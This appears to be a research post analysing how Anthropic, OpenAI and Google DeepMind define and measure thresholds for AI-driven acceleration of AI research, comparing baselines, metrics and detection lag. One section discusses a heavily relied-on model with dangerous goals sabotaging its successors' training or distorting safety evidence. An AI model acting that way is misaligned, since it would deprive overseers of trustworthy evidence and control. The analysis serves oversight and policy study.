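The forecasters' answer about RE-Bench matters for Google DeepMind's alert threshold. They would not have taken a high score as a sign that a large speedup was coming, though a low score can still rule one out.

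In its introduction, METR instead described the threefold speedup as seeing the past three years' worth of improvement, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, every year. This baseline is rolling, and it covers a period of faster progress. If effective compute followed the same pattern as Epoch AI's index, the pace from late 2022 to August 2025 averaged about 11.5 points a year, because progress sped up in April 2024, about halfway through that period. Three times that average is about 34 points a year, compared with 24 for three times the older pace of 8 points.

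A forecaster who believed in August 2025 that the current pace was 15 points a year would therefore have needed to imagine a further speedup of 1.6x to answer the formal question, but 2.3x to answer the version in the introduction, even though both are described as "3x".

METR and its partner worked carefully on the definition, but some participants' written reasons suggested to METR that they had interpreted the concepts differently. The experts generally took a threefold speedup to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme outcomes, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert one above 18%. Asking them to assume a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap.

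The medians are only a rough indication of opinion, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the medians suggestive. Only five of the eight experts had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning, so the group was not typical of AI researchers.

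## Should the pace be compared with the past or with a world without AI help?

A historical baseline is a good measure of normal progress only if progress without AI would have continued at its old pace. That assumption could be wrong if companies have started buying chips faster or slower than before, or if good ideas have become harder to find. A no-AI baseline estimates how fast progress would be now, with today's staff and chips, if AI gave researchers no significant help. Anthropic's policy used a historical baseline in February 2026, a no-AI baseline in April and both in July.

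### Three wordings in five months

The February text, version 3.0, replaced the effective-compute threshold of 2024 and 2025. Under the new version, Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed once it judged that a model could double the 2018–2024 pace of AI progress. The company called this a working definition and did not specify what it meant by progress, so doubling the pace could mean that models' overall capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive.

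Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 2 April, and the company explained on its policy updates page that the doubling it refers to is in the pace of capabilities progress. This mattered five days later, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Users reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that the pace of progress had less than doubled.

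In April, Anthropic changed the baseline from the 2018–2024 pace to the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It described the April changes as minor and did not mention this one on the updates page, though it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the policy's changelog.

Version 3.1 also added a way to cross the threshold that does not depend on the pace of progress. Anthropic would cross it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

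Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other parts of the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, kept the no-AI baseline and added a historical one, which is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without significant AI help.

| | Version 3.0 (February) | Version 3.1 (April) | Version 3.4 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has to double | "AI progress" | pace of aggregate capabilities | pace of aggregate capabilities |
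| Baseline | 2018–2024 | expected pace without significant AI help | that pace and the fastest extended pace seen without significant AI help |
| Cause | a model | plausibly, in substantial part, automated research or engineering | same as April |
| Further acceleration | not required | "could" follow | "seems likely" to follow |

Versions 3.1 and 3.4 share the footnote in which doubling a baseline pace of 9x a year (3x from computing power and 3x from algorithms) gives 81x. With a historical baseline, a company can try to measure the 9x. With a no-AI baseline, it has to estimate what the pace would have been, and doubling that pace means squaring the estimate, which magnifies any error. If the pace without AI is between 7x and 12x a year, double that pace is between 49x and 144x.

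### Two baselines make a higher bar

To cross the July threshold, Anthropic has to double whichever baseline is faster:

required pace = 2 × the larger of (fastest past pace, no-AI pace)

Suppose a company's benchmark index rose 15 points a year in its fastest stretch before AI began to help, and would rise 12 points a year now without AI. The April wording requires twice the current no-AI pace, or 24 points a year. The July wording requires twice the faster of the two paces, or 30. If the no-AI pace were 18, both would require 36. The second baseline can therefore raise the required pace but never lower it. The change from "could" to "seems likely" also makes the threshold harder to cross.

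Using the fastest stretch raises the threshold further. Suppose a company's pace over four successive stretches was 12, 14, 18 and 16 points a year. The average is 15, but doubling the fastest pace sets the threshold at 36, which is 2.4 times the average. Some of the difference between stretches is probably luck, and choosing the highest builds that luck into the baseline. Requiring each stretch to cover at least three generations reduces this effect, because one lucky release cannot make up the whole stretch.

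How much this helps depends on what counts as a generation, which Anthropic does not define. In the six months up to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's top-scoring model changed three times, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, then Opus 4.6, then Mythos Preview. If each change counts, three generations can take as little as six months. If only whole-numbered versions count, three generations take years, and it becomes hard to find a recent stretch without significant AI help.

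The July wording also keeps April's attribution condition, that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. A no-AI baseline is a much stricter test. Suppose a company's pace doubles from 1 to 2, and extra chips alone would have raised it to 1.5. AI caused half of the increase, which most people would call substantial, so the condition holds. But the company is progressing only about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI (2 ÷ 1.5). To double the no-AI pace, AI has to account for at least half of the company's entire pace, not just half of the increase.

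The attribution condition still matters if the company's estimate of the no-AI pace is out of date. An estimate made before a large chip purchase would be too low, and progress from the extra chips could be mistaken for a speedup from AI.

### When AI only makes up for a slowdown

The two baselines give different results when something other than AI changes the pace. In the table, the fastest past pace is set to 1, and each rule requires a pace twice its baseline.

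| Case | Observed pace | No-AI pace | Past baseline only | No-AI baseline only | Both baselines (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. AI makes no difference | 1 | 1 | not crossed | not crossed | not crossed |
| B. AI makes up for a slowdown | 1 | 0.5 | not crossed | crossed | not crossed |
| C. AI doubles a steady pace | 2 | 1 | crossed | crossed | crossed |
| D. People or chips double the pace | 2 | 2 | crossed | not crossed | not crossed |

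The table covers only the baselines, and the thresholds have other conditions. Version 3.0 required that a model be able to bring about the speedup, so Anthropic could have ruled out case D even though that version used a historical baseline. In case C, the July threshold also requires that further acceleration seem likely, so if AI doubled the pace once and the pace then stayed at 2, Anthropic could decide that the threshold had not been crossed.

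The no-AI rule gives the more sensible answer in case D, because the company has sped up without AI doing any of the work. Case B is harder. In the changelog for version 3.4, Anthropic says it would not cross the threshold if overall progress were constant or slowing but AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Its reason is that there could then be a strong argument that the trend would continue rather than accelerate, provided the slowdown from other causes kept offsetting the speedup from AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

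The footnote's numbers can illustrate the ruling. Suppose chip supplies tighten and ideas become harder to find, so computing power grows 1.5x a year instead of 3x, and people working without AI would improve algorithms 2x a year instead of 3x. Without AI, overall progress would be 1.5 × 2 = 3x a year. With AI, algorithms improve 6x a year, so overall progress is 1.5 × 6 = 9x, the same as before the slowdown. AI has doubled the pace, because one year of progress with AI equals two years without it (3 × 3 = 9). But new models are not arriving any faster than before the slowdown, so safety teams have as much time as they did then.

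If the no-AI baseline were used alone, a company could also cross the threshold when its progress was unusually slow. Suppose the pace without AI fell to a quarter of its old level, and AI raised it to half. The company would cross the 2x threshold while progressing more slowly than ever before, which would give safety teams more time to prepare each safeguard. That is a good reason not to use the no-AI baseline as the only test of whether progress is too fast for oversight to keep up.

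But Anthropic's reasoning depends on the slowdown continuing. In the example, AI makes algorithmic research about 2.6 times as fast as it would be without AI (log 6 ÷ log 2). If chip supplies recovered and people could again improve algorithms 3x a year without AI, the same AI tools would raise that to about 17x. Computing power would grow 3x, so progress would be about 51x a year. That is nearly double the old pace (1.8 times), even though the AI had not improved. A chip shortage can end within a year or two, which may be less time than a company needs to prepare.

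The slowdown only has to level off, not reverse, while AI keeps improving. Suppose the speedup from AI doubles every three years, and other factors halve the pace over the first three years and then stop changing.

| Year | No-AI pace | Speedup from AI | Observed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1x | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2x | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4x | 2 |

A company using only the no-AI baseline would meet the threshold in year 3. Under the July rule, it would not do so until year 6, by which time AI would already be providing three-quarters of its progress.

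Epoch AI thinks that the growth of training compute could slow after 2027, about when companies expect AI to do much more of their research. The slowdown from compute and the speedup from AI could roughly cancel out for a while, so a company that tracked only its overall pace would see nothing unusual.

The words "observe or expect" reduce the problem. If Anthropic saw that a chip shortage was about to end, it could count the doubling it expected to follow. To do so, it would have to estimate the no-AI pace throughout the slowdown, which the July rule would not otherwise require while the observed pace was flat.

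### Depending on AI without speeding up

Another objection to the ruling is that relying heavily on AI is dangerous at any speed. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk from automated research, but criticises the argument for it, partly because it rules out only full automation. METR thinks progress could still speed up greatly if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction of research.

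If a chip shortage kept that company's progress flat, it would not cross the July threshold by either test, even though almost all of its research would involve AI systems. Its models could not replace all its researchers, because people would still choose the direction of the research, and its pace would not have doubled.

This matters because a model with dangerous goals could use that position to influence how its successors are trained or to distort the evidence about their safety. Also, if the company found signs of sabotage and withdrew its AI tools, its pace of progress would halve in case B, as it would in case C. The speedup relative to the no-AI pace therefore measures how much progress a company would give up by switching off its AI, which the historical comparison does not.

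Anthropic could reply that a separate threshold in its policy covers this danger. Regardless of the pace of progress, that threshold applies to AI systems that a company relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. The policy names AI used extensively inside major AI companies as the most likely near-term example.

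The separate threshold makes the ruling easier to defend but leads to weaker requirements. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to report on its systems' capabilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the overall risk. Crossing it does not make a model "highly capable" under the policy, so it cannot trigger the outside review or the delay that the automated-research threshold can. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can ask for an outside review regardless.

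A threshold with less demanding requirements, measured against the pace without AI help, could fill the gap. Anthropic writes that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds that trigger less demanding versions of the same measures. Several of those measures, such as keeping complete logs of AI development work, make sense for any company that depends heavily on AI, however fast it is progressing.

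False alarms from such a threshold would have fairly minor consequences. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February policy, the company's commitment at the automated-research threshold is to pursue the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. It started on some of them without waiting for the threshold, and by April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security projects that the roadmap called for. A company that had to halt development on crossing a threshold would have much more reason to worry about false alarms.

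### Estimating a pace that nobody can observe

No leading AI company still develops its models without AI, so there is no AI-free company to compare with. Even if one existed, it could copy methods that other companies had found with AI help. A company can't use its own past for the comparison either, because its staff, chips and unsolved problems have all changed since then.

The simplest way to estimate the pace without AI help is to extend the old trend. If models improved by 15 points a year before AI helped much, the company assumes they would still improve by 15 points a year without it. This makes the no-AI baseline almost the same as the historical one, so the estimate fails when the pace without AI would differ from the past pace, as in cases B and D.

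A better estimate starts from the inputs to research. METR recommended that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on the inputs to AI research, as earlier signs of a change in pace. The same records would help estimate the pace without AI. If staff and research compute had kept growing at their old rates, that pace would probably be close to the old one, apart from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find. If compute had grown much faster, some of the speedup would have happened without AI. Turning the records into a number still requires the exponent *a*, which sets how strongly labour affects the speed of research, and nobody has measured it well.

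A company can also work out the pace without AI by dividing the observed pace by an estimate of how much AI speeds up progress. Staff surveys are the easiest way to get that estimate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model told METR in the autumn of 2026 that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

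How much a 12x gain in productivity speeds up progress depends on the model of research. An exponent of about 0.19, implied by Anthropic's April figures, gives a 1.6x speedup. Redwood's model, with an exponent of 0.55 and a third of progress coming from larger training runs, gives about 3x. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Dividing 1.9 by each speedup, the pace without AI help would be about 1.2 times the pre-October pace using Anthropic's figures and 0.6 times using Redwood's model.

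One answer implies that people and chips sped up progress by a fifth and AI did the rest, while the other implies that progress without AI would have slowed by more than a third in about a year. The second seems unlikely because it would require a sudden slowdown in other factors. More likely, employees overstated their gains, which would be consistent with METR's earlier experiment with developers. METR obtained the 12x figure from informal polls and interviews, so neither calculation should carry much weight.

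METR also gives a more direct estimate, that AI caused the majority of the acceleration, which loosely limits the no-AI pace. The pace rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused just over half of that rise, the no-AI pace would be just under 1.45 and the speedup from AI would be about 1.3x. If AI caused all of it, the no-AI pace would be 1 and the speedup would be 1.9x. A finding that AI caused "most" of an acceleration is therefore compatible with a wide range of speedups over a no-AI baseline.

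Survey results can also depend on the answer options. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR found that the lowest answer available was "unlikely", meaning any probability below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

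Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. METR noted that following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could push the results downwards, although it had no evidence of strong pressure. One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a no, and it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

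This survey asked about replacing researchers, not about the pace of work without AI, but a survey about the pace would have the same weaknesses. METR recommends more respondents, neutral wording and letting people answer with any percentage. Even with these changes, people would have to estimate how their work would go without tools they use all day, and METR doubts that such estimates are well calibrated.

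An experiment would avoid some of this. A company could give randomly chosen teams no AI tools for several months and compare their results with those of other teams. But a few months is short for research, and the teams without AI would still benefit from code and findings that other teams produced with it. The experiment would also slow down the company's researchers, which few managers would accept while racing competitors. It would measure how fast teams work, and the company would still have to work out what that meant for how fast its models improve.

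The July wording makes this uncertainty less harmful in one respect. A company whose pace is 1.5 times its fastest past pace has not crossed the threshold, whatever its no-AI pace. It needs to estimate the no-AI pace only after its observed pace has doubled, and then only to check whether progress without AI would now be faster than its fastest past pace. Estimates of 0.4 or 0.9 times that past pace lead to the same answer. Under the April wording, the result depended on the estimate, so a company progressing at 1.8 times its old pace would cross the threshold if it estimated its no-AI pace at 0.9 times the old pace, but not if it estimated that the two were equal.

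The remaining discretion favours the company. Suppose its pace is 2.2 times its fastest past pace. If it judges that its researchers' better ideas would have raised its pace to 1.2 times that past pace without AI, the multiplier falls to 1.8, below the 2x threshold. An outsider with the benchmark scores could check the 2.2 but not the 1.2, which depends on who had which idea and how much the AI contributed.

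Anthropic treats much of that information as secret. It told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would give competitors a plan for going faster. That is a serious reason for secrecy when the danger is the speed of AI progress.

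Full access does not remove the uncertainty either. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much. He said the company planned to publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. In that analysis, Anthropic could give its estimate of the pace without AI as a range and explain its method, without describing any of the research advances.

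## Which versions of the threshold has the record so far crossed?

Published growth rates are detailed enough to test several of these definitions on the same period, from 2024 to November 2026. The central estimate of the pace of AI progress ranges from 0.8 to 2.3 times normal, depending on the definition.

METR estimated the last two multipliers in the table. The others are original calculations from published growth rates, and no company has adopted them. For task length, the multiplier is the baseline doubling time divided by the recent one. For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), it is a ratio of points gained per year, and for effective compute, it is a ratio of logarithms.

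| Metric | Recent pace | Baseline | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | doubling every 89 days (2024 to late 2025) | 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 2.3 |
| Task length | doubling every 89 days | 131 days (2023 to late 2025) | 1.5 |
| Task length | doubling every four months (later estimates) | 207 days | 1.7 |
| Task length | doubling every four months | 131 days | 1.1 |
| ECI | 15 points a year (since April 2024) | 8 points (before April 2024) | 1.9 |
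| ECI | 14 to 15 points a year | 13 to 17 points (2024 alone) | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Effective compute | 15x a year (compute 5x, algorithms 3x) | 35x (2018 to early 2024) | 0.8 |
| Effective compute | 30x a year (compute 5x, algorithms 6x) | 35x | 1.0 |
| Effective compute | 300x a year (compute 5x, algorithms 60x) | 35x | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's model generation, in ECI points | 14 to 15 points a year | 11 to 17 points (2024) | 0.8 to 1.3 (threshold: 5) |
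| Anthropic's own index, Anthropic models | since October 2025 | before October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own index, all developers | since October 2025 | before October 2025 | 1.4 |

Only the top row passes 2x. It combines the fastest estimate of recent growth in task length with the slowest baseline.

### Changing the baseline or the data window

Changing the baseline from 207 days to 131 lowers the task-length multiplier from 2.3 to 1.5, even though the recent pace is the same. A company that uses the 131-day trend as a baseline is largely comparing recent progress with itself, because that trend includes every model in the 89-day trend.

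Changing the window has a similar effect. The later estimates of about four months per doubling give a 1.7x speedup over the same 207-day doubling time. Against the 89-day trend, that pace would be a slowdown to about 0.7x, though differences in method and METR's March correction could explain much of the difference.

The 2.3x also mixes two sets of tasks, because the 207 days comes from METR's original suite and the 89 days from the enlarged one. On the original suite, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days, which gives 1.9x (207 ÷ 109). On the enlarged suite, the long-run doubling time is 196 days, which gives 2.2x (196 ÷ 89). The choice of tasks can therefore determine whether the result exceeds 2x.

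Poleg's chart of METR's results file, which includes models up to April 2026, shows task length doubling about every 188 days over the long run and about every 129 days since 2023. Against these baselines, doubling every four months is a speedup of 1.5x and 1.1x, respectively. Epoch AI looked for the date when the trend in task length changed, instead of choosing a window in advance, and found that it sped up by 40% in October 2024.

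For the index, the result depends most on the baseline. The best score rose about 17 points in 2024, from about 126 at the start of the year to 142.7 in December, when OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's two fitted lines imply a gain of only 13 points, because o1 scored well above the trend. If OpenAI had released o1 a month later, the best 2024 score in Epoch AI's table of reasoning models would have been o1-mini's 136.6, and the year's gain would have been about 11 points.

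Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, 11 points above o1's score eleven months earlier, a rate of about 12 points a year. An assessor would have reported a slowdown to 0.7x if they compared this rate with the 17 points gained in 2024, or a speedup of 1.5x if they compared it with the trend before April 2024.

Epoch AI's data also allow a baseline that does not depend on dates. Models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year since September 2024, compared with 14 for the overall frontier, a ratio of 2.3. But the 6-point rate is probably slower than the normal pace would have been if reasoning training had never been invented, because developers moved much of their effort to reasoning models.

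### Why effective compute gives lower numbers

Even with a long historical baseline for every metric, the results differ. Task length gives 1.7x to 2.3x, the index gives 1.9x and effective compute gives 0.8x to 1.6x. The arithmetic for effective compute is:

- log 15 ÷ log 35 = 0.8
- log 30 ÷ log 35 = 1.0
- log 300 ÷ log 35 = 1.6

The 0.8x multiplier is probably too low. Anthropic's 35x baseline included a 3x gain from post-training enhancements, while the 3x estimate for algorithms covers only pre-training. Including the same 3x post-training gain raises the recent pace to 45x a year and the multiplier to 1.1x.

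The 1.6x is probably too high because the 60x is a catch-up rate, while Anthropic built its baseline from estimates of how training methods improve across the whole field. A catch-up rate for 2018 to 2024 would probably have been faster than 35x, which would make the multiplier smaller. The 1.0x uses the estimate by Ho and colleagues for the best models. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range, but it is the closest to what the old threshold was meant to measure.

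Doubling the 35x pace requires growth of 1,225x a year. If computing power grows 5x, methods have to improve 245x. The closest estimate in the literature is the top of MIRI's interval for catch-up, 200x a year. Combined with 5x growth in computing power, that would give the 1,000x that Anthropic used as its rounded threshold. On every central estimate, progress has not crossed the effective-compute threshold that Anthropic used from October 2024 to February 2026.

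The low result does not mean that models improved slowly. The table's estimates of algorithmic progress all use data from 2025 or earlier, so they would not show a speedup in 2026.

### OpenAI's fivefold rule in index points

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the company's Critical threshold, objects that OpenAI gives no way to judge whether two generational improvements are equivalent. The ECI can be used to compare them. Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, so the step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generational improvement, was about 4.4 points.

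The required pace depends on how long that step should have taken in 2024.

| Reading of the 2024 pace | Points a year in 2024 | Five times that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 points every 20 weeks (OpenAI's four-week example, times five) | 11 | 57 |
| 4.4 points every 120 days (the gap between o1 and o3 in Epoch AI's table) | 13 | 67 |
| The record's actual rise in 2024 | 17 | 85 |

A company would have to gain 4.4 points every 28 days in the first row and every 24 days in the second. The first rate is about 57 points a year, so three months of progress would add 14 points, about as much as the field now gains in a year.

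The current pace of 14 to 15 points a year is 0.8 to 1.3 times these 2024 paces. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models put the step anywhere from 1.6 to 7.6 points, but this uncertainty doesn't change the answer. Even a 1.6-point step every four weeks adds up to 21 points a year, which is faster than the field's current pace.

A single release can't meet the rule, because the speedup has to last several months. Anthropic measured 67 points a year for Claude Mythos Preview over 61 days, which would exceed the 57 in the table if Anthropic's index were on the same scale as Epoch AI's.

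A release with a new whole number can also be a smaller improvement than the example step. GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3 and scored 150, a gain of 2.9 points, or about two-thirds of a generation by this measure. If OpenAI had counted it as a full generation, its pace would have looked about 50% faster than the scores support.

### When each version would have been crossed

The dates below are also original calculations, except for the date of Anthropic's announcement. Each calculated date is the earliest point at which the figures pass the required multiple.

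| Version of the threshold | First crossed | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the record ECI score over a calendar year, against 8 points a year | December 2024 (2.1x) | 1.8x to 1.9x |
| Task-length trend since 2024, against the trend since 2019 | January 2026, when METR published the 89 days (2.2x to 2.3x) | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Anthropic's own index, against its earlier trend | April 2026 (2x or more with two of three breakpoints) | 1.9x |
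| Anthropic's current rule, counting expected progress | 10 November 2026, by Anthropic's determination | crossed |
| Effective compute, against 35x a year | not crossed | 0.8x to 1.6x |
| OpenAI's fivefold generation | not crossed | 0.8x to 1.3x |

The first and last crossings are 23 months apart. Three of the four reversed because a later estimate or a longer window brought the multiplier back below 2. A company that uses one of these measures therefore has to decide whether it would lift its safeguards after a lower reading. Keeping them would be safer, since a drop in the estimate from 2.3x to 1.7x does not establish that the danger has passed.

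Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to stop comparing its pace with 2018–2024 also affected the date. The METR estimate of 1.9x compares Anthropic's models with a period that began around the time the whole field sped up. If Anthropic's models had also sped up 1.9x in 2024, as the best public models did, their pace since October 2025 would be about 3.6 times their pace before the 2024 speedup (1.9 × 1.9). On that assumption, Anthropic would have comfortably passed the pace test in the February 2026 version, though that version also required a model to be capable of causing the doubling.

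### None of these multipliers shows that AI caused the change

AI research assistants contributed least to the earliest crossing. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing AI safety research, Popst points out that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools began to help researchers much. Based on anecdotes, he doubts that anyone at an AI company worked faster because of AI before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex.

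His date may be somewhat late, since Anthropic's staff reported a 50% productivity gain in 2025, but the index had sped up well before then.

The 1.9x for Anthropic's models differs because METR collected separate evidence about its cause. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

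With that 80%, we can estimate the multiplier against a world without AI help. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, and AI accounts for about 0.7 of that 0.9 rise. Without AI the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.2). At the top of METR's interval, a pace of 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1x. The pace is therefore less than double either baseline in Anthropic's current policy at METR's central figures, but more than double both at its highest.

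Anthropic's baseline may also be faster than METR's, because it is the fastest extended stretch of past progress, while METR's is the average for the whole period before October 2025. METR acknowledged that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If an earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, measuring against it would lower the multiplier from 1.9 to 1.6.

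Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes instead that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report. She tests the claim that AI caused the doubling by working out how much faster researchers would have to be:

1. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so better methods have to account for the whole doubling. That means methods improving perhaps 2x to 3x as fast as before.
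2. If researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or about 4x to 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain needed today is higher, perhaps 10x.

Cotra notes how well this fits the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported.

The agreement is real, but it is weak evidence. Infobae reports that METR considered the staff polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a personal gain is not a company-wide one. The second step also depends on the exponent *a* being 0.5. With *a* = 0.3, the same speedup in methods would take between 10x and 39x the labour, even before ideas get harder to find, and a reported 12x would no longer be clearly enough. Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain. Her calculation shows that a doubling caused by AI is consistent with what the staff say. A much smaller reported gain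 would have made that doubling hard to believe.

### What the companies have declared

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than 2x. Zinner traces what followed through the successive versions of the company's prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
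- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past. The amended prospectus also said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it reported that it had determined that the threshold was met. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

The 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 puts that model below the threshold but calls the assessment uncertain. This does not conflict with the determination, which Anthropic based on expected progress.

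The determination fits the calculations above. The best outside estimate of the observed pace is just below 2x, so a company that expected even slightly faster progress from its next models would expect to pass 2x. But the prospectus does not identify those future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it saw. Outsiders can check the 1.9x against a range of other estimates, but they cannot check the forecast that the determination was based on.

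METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, almost four months before the announcement. But according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, according to Fortune (2026). This was a goal the company had set for itself, not a threshold in its safety framework. Under that framework, the highest rating it has given for self-improvement is High, for GPT-6.2 Astra.

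The index supports OpenAI's position that it has not reached Critical under the speedup test. However, the pace of 14 to 15 points a year is for the best public models from all developers, and OpenAI's unreleased models could be improving faster, as Anthropic's were. If OpenAI's internal pace had also doubled, to about 30 points a year, it would be 1.8 to 2.6 times the 2024 pace, which is at most about half of what the rule requires.

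OpenAI's data on research tasks also suggest that AI still depends on people. The company estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These gains are large, but they measure what agents can do by themselves, and OpenAI could not calculate a multiplier for its overall progress from them.

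Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to compare with the record. Its February 2025 wording gave 2x the 2020–2024 pace as an example, and by that measure the index would now show 1.7x to 1.9x, depending on whether the baseline includes 2024. The current wording names no number, and its condition that AI caused the speedup would probably decide the result. Most of the 1.7x dates from the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

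## How long would it take to notice that the pace had doubled?

Epoch AI dates the near-doubling in the pace of the best models to April 2024, but it used data that run to at least November 2025, so the new pace was about 19 months old when it was measured. A company that tracked its own models closely could notice a change sooner, but it would still take months, because developers have to build several models at the new pace before anyone can measure it.

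### Why scores lag behind tools

Suppose a company's researchers get a much better AI assistant in January, and the research they do with it takes four months to reach finished models. The company's scores start to rise faster in May. If the company then needs six months of new models to be sure the change is real, it finds out in November. By then its researchers probably have a newer assistant whose effect on their work does not yet show in any score.

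Insiders find out earlier than outsiders, because they can score a model as soon as it finishes training. If a company releases its models three months after finishing them, an outsider in the example finds out the following February.

### A worked example

Suppose a company's benchmark index has been rising 15 points a year, and the pace doubles to 30. The company finishes a model every two months. Assume the scores have a typical scatter of 2 points around the trend line, because some models turn out unusually well and the tests are imprecise.

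To measure the new pace, the company fits a line through its models since the change. The *standard error* of the slope is the typical size of the error that chance puts into it:

standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the models' dates from their average date)

After four months there are three models, dated 0, 2 and 4 months after the change. Their distances from the average date are 2, 0 and 2 months, or 1/6, 0 and 1/6 of a year. The square root of the summed squares is about 0.24, so the standard error of the estimated pace is 2 ÷ 0.24, or about 8.5 points a year. The true gap between the new pace and the old one is 15 points a year, or 1.8 standard errors. A fourth model at six months cuts the standard error to 5.4 points a year, which makes the gap 2.8 standard errors.

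| Months since the change | Models | Gap in standard errors, scatter of 2 | Gap in standard errors, scatter of 3 | Progress made, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 10 | 6 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 20 |

Analysts often treat a gap of two standard errors as real, because a company whose pace had not changed would see one that large only about 2% of the time. But chance can also hide a real doubling. With a scatter of 2, a company whose pace had doubled would pass that test about four times in ten after four months and about eight in ten after six. By then it would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year. With a scatter of 3, it would need eight months for a similar chance of passing, and by then would have made as much progress as it used to make in 16 months.

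Published data suggest that a scatter of 2 is realistic. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the models that set records in 2026 extend about 2.6 to 3.2 points either side of the score, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.6 to 2 points per model. In the same data, 12 Anthropic models, starting with Claude 3 Opus (February 2024), each scored higher than every earlier Anthropic model. Their scores lie about 1.7 points from a straight line, and they came out every two and a half months on average. With those figures, the gap would reach 2.6 standard errors after five months.

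Epoch AI also publishes a range that it gives a 90% chance of containing the next record-setting model's score. If the field's pace had doubled on 9 June 2026, a model exactly on the new trend would not have scored above that range until mid-November, again about five months later. The range dates from September. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November report on a new statistical method for the index, which Epoch AI says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

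Anthropic's first real case closely resembles the example. Four record-setting models over about six months, ending with Mythos Preview, showed that progress had sped up, but not whether the speedup was 1.9x or 4.3x.

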